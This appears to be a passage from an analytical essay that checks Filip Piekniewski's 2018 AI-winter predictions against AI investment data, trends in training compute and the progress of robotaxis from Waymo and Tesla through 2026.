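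The trend broke without an AI winter. Later estimates put the doubling time at roughly 6 to 10 months. Over four years, compute grows about 18,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, 256-fold if it doubles every 6 months, and only about 28-fold if it doubles every 10 months. Companies could afford the slower pace, and after Chinchilla they also got more out of each unit of compute. The argument was right that the 2018 trend was unsustainable, but wrong that growth in compute had to either continue at that rate or collapse.

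In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues showed that progress in several areas, including image classification and translation, had depended heavily on more compute. They warned that continuing in the same way was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and concluded that progress would need much more efficient methods, which might come from within deep learning. Chinchilla was a modest example of such a method. Their warning was more careful than the forecasts of a winter, and it has held up better because it allowed for the possibility that people would respond.

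### From diminishing returns to reasoning models

The worry came back in late 2024, two years after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The Stack's *Is an AI winter coming?* described fears of "diminishing returns" after a report that GPT models were improving less with each new version. But OpenAI had already found another use for compute in "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. It released its first, o1, in September 2024. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and the training program reinforces whatever led to correct answers. By the end of 2025, nearly every major laboratory had such models, according to Willison (2025).

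Chollet's call in 2018 for "something new" therefore looks partly right, because predicting ever more text was not enough by itself. But developers added the new training to large language models instead of replacing them, as Piekniewski had expected.

### Did investment ever halve?

The table applies the test of a 50% fall in annual investment. The 2018 figure comes from Ng's newsletter and covers only venture capital. The other figures cover private investment in AI worldwide and come from successive editions of the AI Index.

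| Year | Change from the year before | Fell by half? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Up more than 70% | No |
| 2019 | Up 5.7% | No |
| 2020 | Up 9.3% | No |
| 2021 | More than doubled | No |
| 2022 | Down 26.7% | No |
| 2023 | Down slightly | No |
| 2024 | Up 44.5% | No |

Piekniewski's impression of 2020 was wrong, since private investment rose that year despite the pandemic. He was closer to the truth in predicting that money for new startups would dry up first. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* records that the number of newly funded AI companies fell in 2020 for the third year running, as more money went to fewer firms. But the number had recovered by 2023, and the predicted collapse did not follow.

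The nearest thing to an AI winter came in 2022 and 2023, and it looks much worse on the AI Index's broader measure, total corporate investment, which includes mergers and share offerings. That total fell by about a third in 2022 and about a fifth in 2023, a combined fall of roughly 47%. The combined figure is approximate because the Index revises its data between editions. Anyone measuring from the 2021 peak instead of from year to year would have come close to declaring an AI winter in the year after ChatGPT appeared. But interest rates had risen, technology investment of every kind had dropped, and a large part of the 2023 fall was in mergers. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, was growing rapidly at the time. Someone who looks only at investment can easily mistake a general downturn for disappointment with AI.

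The sums have become much larger since 2024. In 2025 OpenAI arranged a funding round of up to $40 billion, and that September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $13 billion. Each round was larger than the $9.3 billion that venture funds put into all AI startups in 2018. Rounds of this size make a halving in 2025 very unlikely.

A bust could still come. The strongest argument for one is that the models may not earn enough to justify what investors have paid, even if they keep improving. The September 2025 round valued Anthropic at $183 billion, a price that depends on enormous future profits. In late 2024, The Stack had already quoted the complaint that such valuations "are largely based on a fantasy". If the tools save businesses less than they hoped, businesses will spend less on them and the profits will not arrive. Investment is also so concentrated in a few companies that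 one or two failed fundraisings could cut the annual total sharply.

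## Self-driving cars after the prediction, 2018 to 2026

Piekniewski expected self-driving cars to disappoint, and the disappointment to spread until it ended the AI boom. The cars did disappoint for about five years, and several large companies gave up on them, but the boom continued in the rest of AI.

### The promises and his forecasts

Piekniewski was arguing against extravagant promises about self-driving cars. In 2013 the investor Marc Andreessen said that Google "basically has them working", in a discussion that Piekniewski quoted eight years later. Elon Musk called the problem essentially solved in 2016. He postponed Tesla's planned self-driving trip across the United States from the end of 2017 to summer 2018, and that August he told investors that it was no longer a priority. In April 2019, when Tesla needed to raise money, he promised a million robotaxis (taxis with no human driver)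 in 2020.

Piekniewski responded with his own dates, though he had given none for the AI winter. The table lists his main forecasts about the cars and the status of each in December 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google will keep paying for Waymo for perhaps ten years, unless one of its cars kills somebody | 2018 | Undecided |
| No million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Right |
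| No fully autonomous Tesla in 2020, and most likely none through at least 2023 | 2019 | Right |
| Nothing "really usable by 2025" without a scientific breakthrough | 2019 | Right about Tesla, wrong about Waymo |
| Without a breakthrough, at best slow, heavily geofenced local services for decades | 2019 | Wrong about speed and size, right so far about geofencing |
| Uber and Lyft drivers "here to stay for the foreseeable future" | 2021 | Right so far |

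Piekniewski correctly predicted that there would not be a million robotaxis within two years, or even one before 2023. The second prediction was riskier than the first, which any sensible person could have made.

The 2025 forecast is harder to judge. Piekniewski made it in a paragraph about Tesla, whose robotaxis still had supervisors on board when they began service in 2025. But he also called self-driving cars in general a "pipe dream" without a breakthrough, and Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. He never defined a breakthrough, so a defender could say that one had happened. Neural networks improved a great deal, but Waymo's cars still rely on the same combination of maps, laser sensors and remote staff as in 2018, so it is hard to credit their success to a single discovery.

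### The companies that gave up

Self-driving car companies ran into trouble soon after Piekniewski's post. By October 2018, he could cite reports that Waymo's cars near Phoenix struggled to turn left or merge onto a freeway. Cars from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, could not always tell whether an object was moving. "Nothing is on schedule," a GM source told Reuters. In 2019, Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value by 40%, and Apple took over the startup Drive.ai, reportedly days before it would have run out of cash.

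Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020 to the startup Aurora, in a deal Piekniewski described as essentially paying Aurora to take it. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota a few months later. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI, which they had both backed, and it closed.

Cruise lasted longer. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

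This is close to what Piekniewski had expected to happen to Waymo, except that it happened to another company and the victim survived. Waymo has not had an equally clear test. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody could reasonably blame the Waymo, and the company kept expanding.

### Waymo and Tesla in late 2026

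*Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities and lists 15 more as next. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) summarises a Semafor report that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In 2021, Piekniewski thought Waymo was in no position to grow beyond "a few 'joy-ride' geofenced suburbs".

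The best figures on rides come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the best week of the spring. Nearly half the miles the cars drove in California that quarter were without a passenger. Waymo's cars also use freeways, though the company suspended this for more than two months before resuming at the end of July.

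Waymo publishes its own safety comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026. The company reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that the law requires it to file, and it publishes enough detail for outsiders to repeat the calculation.

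The comparison is limited because the human figures leave out freeways and, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The evidence on injuries is strong, but there is too little data to compare deaths reliably. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, so ordinary drivers would have had only three or four over the distance compared.

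Tesla is well behind but growing fast. It started in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a supervisor in each. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors by August 2026. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December. Tesla did not make clear whether the 10 million miles include supervised driving.

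In October Musk declared that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla's driverless cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin in a week, compared with a Waymo average of 406,000. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the Waymo average was from the spring and was for one city. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationwide that spring, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week.

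### Why rare situations are hard to learn

Piekniewski's technical reason for pessimism, which he explained most fully in 2019, was that he thought systems that learn from examples can't learn to handle rare situations. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each comes up once in 100 million miles, a car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. But a company that recorded 100 million miles would have only about one example of each.

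Piekniewski gave several reasons why more data helps less than one might expect. Training usually lowers the average error over all the examples, so a network can get a one-in-a-million case completely wrong with almost no effect on its score. Engineers can give rare cases more weight, but only if they already know about them. Human drivers also avoid awkward situations when they can, which keeps those situations out of the recordings. And the situations change over time, partly because people behave differently around cars with no driver. In his view, simulation does not solve this, because engineers can simulate only the situations they have anticipated.

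The Cruise accident fits this description well, because there were probably few recordings of a pedestrian trapped under a car after another vehicle had thrown her there.

Waymo avoids part of the problem by using detailed maps that record lanes, kerbs and traffic signals in advance, so the software does not have to work out the layout of a junction while driving through it. Keeping the cars inside the mapped area also limits the variety of roads they drive on.

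Laser sensors, known as lidar, send out pulses of light and time their return. If a pulse takes *t* seconds to come back, the object is *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. The car can therefore detect something solid 30 metres ahead even if no network can identify it, which matters a great deal after a crash like Uber's in 2018. Piekniewski accepted that lidar made cars much safer, but he objected that it shows where things are and not what they are about to do.

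When Waymo's software can't decide how to proceed, a remote worker can advise it. According to Hubbard, this happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. So the car only has to detect when it needs help and stop somewhere safe, which is much easier than understanding every strange situation. Stopping safely is still not trivial, since Cruise's car dragged the woman while trying to pull over.

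Tesla is a better test of Piekniewski's argument because it relies on cameras rather than lidar, and on networks trained with driving from its customers' cars. Half a million driverless miles in a week is more than his argument would suggest. But Tesla also still relies on people. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk said in early December that the company's Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, get stuck and that staff drive them remotely.

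Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving until 2022, thinks the job is far from finished. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. An impressive demonstration may therefore come very early in the process. He also suggested that companies with remote staff had only moved the driver out of sight. That is too strong for Waymo if its staff step in once every 200 miles, but he is right that a car called "driverless" may still depend on people.

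On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has marked every New Year since. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even in a limited part of one major US city, before 2032. Waymo now offers something very close to that in 15 cities. In recent scorecards, Brooks has argued that "self-driving" used to mean a car that needed no human help, and that people have since relaxed the definition. He is right about the change, but passengers probably care more about getting a ride. On any ordinary reading, he was too pessimistic by several years, even though he had thought about the question more carefully than most.

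### Four hundred cars among six million

In a July 2025 Hacker News thread, one reader complained that forecasters like Piekniewski keep postponing the collapse they predict. Another replied that his self-driving forecast needed no adjustment and still stood after seven years. A reader who lived in Los Angeles disagreed, because Waymos were constantly driving around there. The defender answered that there were only 400 of them in a city with more than six million cars. A fourth reader said that the growth rate is what counts, since ten doublings multiply a number by about 1,000.

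The complaint is partly justified for Piekniewski's forecast about AI as a whole. In 2021 he admitted that the boom was taking longer to end than he had expected, but said he was still convinced it would end. The complaint is less justified for his forecasts about cars, because he named years in advance and some of them were right.

The argument about numbers can now be checked against Waymo's Los Angeles fleet, which had more than 900 cars by September 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. That is about one car in 6,700, so the defender's point still holds. But the comparison is odd because most of the six million cars are parked most of the time. Waymo's California cars each drove roughly 15,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, more than a typical private car covers in a year.

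Waymo's Los Angeles fleet grew from 400 cars to 900 in 14 months, doubling about once a year. At that rate, ten doublings from 400 would give the city about 400,000 Waymos by 2035, or about 7% of its cars. Few things keep doubling for that long, and rides in California have been growing more slowly than the fleet. Waymo's plans are also a poor guide. In 2018 it planned to buy up to 60,000 vans, but eight years later it has about 4,000 vehicles of all kinds.

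The defender also said that self-driving companies lose money, and this claim has held up best. The division of Google's parent, Alphabet, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on $372 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. Some of that loss came from Alphabet's other experimental businesses. "Fiasco" no longer seems the right word for a service that gives 1.5 million rides a month in one state, but nobody has yet shown that it can cover its costs.

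### Why the disappointment did not spread

Private investment in AI rose in 2020 and more than doubled in 2021, the two years in which Uber and Lyft stopped developing their own self-driving cars. Piekniewski had expected setbacks in self-driving to spread to the rest of AI, but investment was growing despite them even before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month after Argo AI closed.

One reason is that much of the money for self-driving cars came from carmakers, taxi companies and Alphabet. When GM or Uber decided it had spent enough, it closed or gave away its self-driving unit and went back to its main business. It had no stake in a speech-recognition startup to sell in a panic.

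The other reason is that a self-driving car has to be right almost every time, because an error can kill someone. A program that drafts an email or suggests a line of code can be wrong quite often and still be worth paying for, since a person can check its work. Failure at driving was therefore poor evidence about the rest of AI. Piekniewski came close to saying this himself in 2021 while promoting his own company's automated shops. He wrote that they had none of the liability problems of driving and "a completely different risk/reward profile".

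Alphabet's accounts give an idea of how separate the self-driving and AI businesses have become. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026), the company's chief executive, reported that revenue had grown 17% in search and 82% in cloud computing, and he credited much of this to AI. His one item on Waymo, near the end, was about a new vehicle. In the following quarter, Waymo's division brought in 0.29% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion even after the division's loss.
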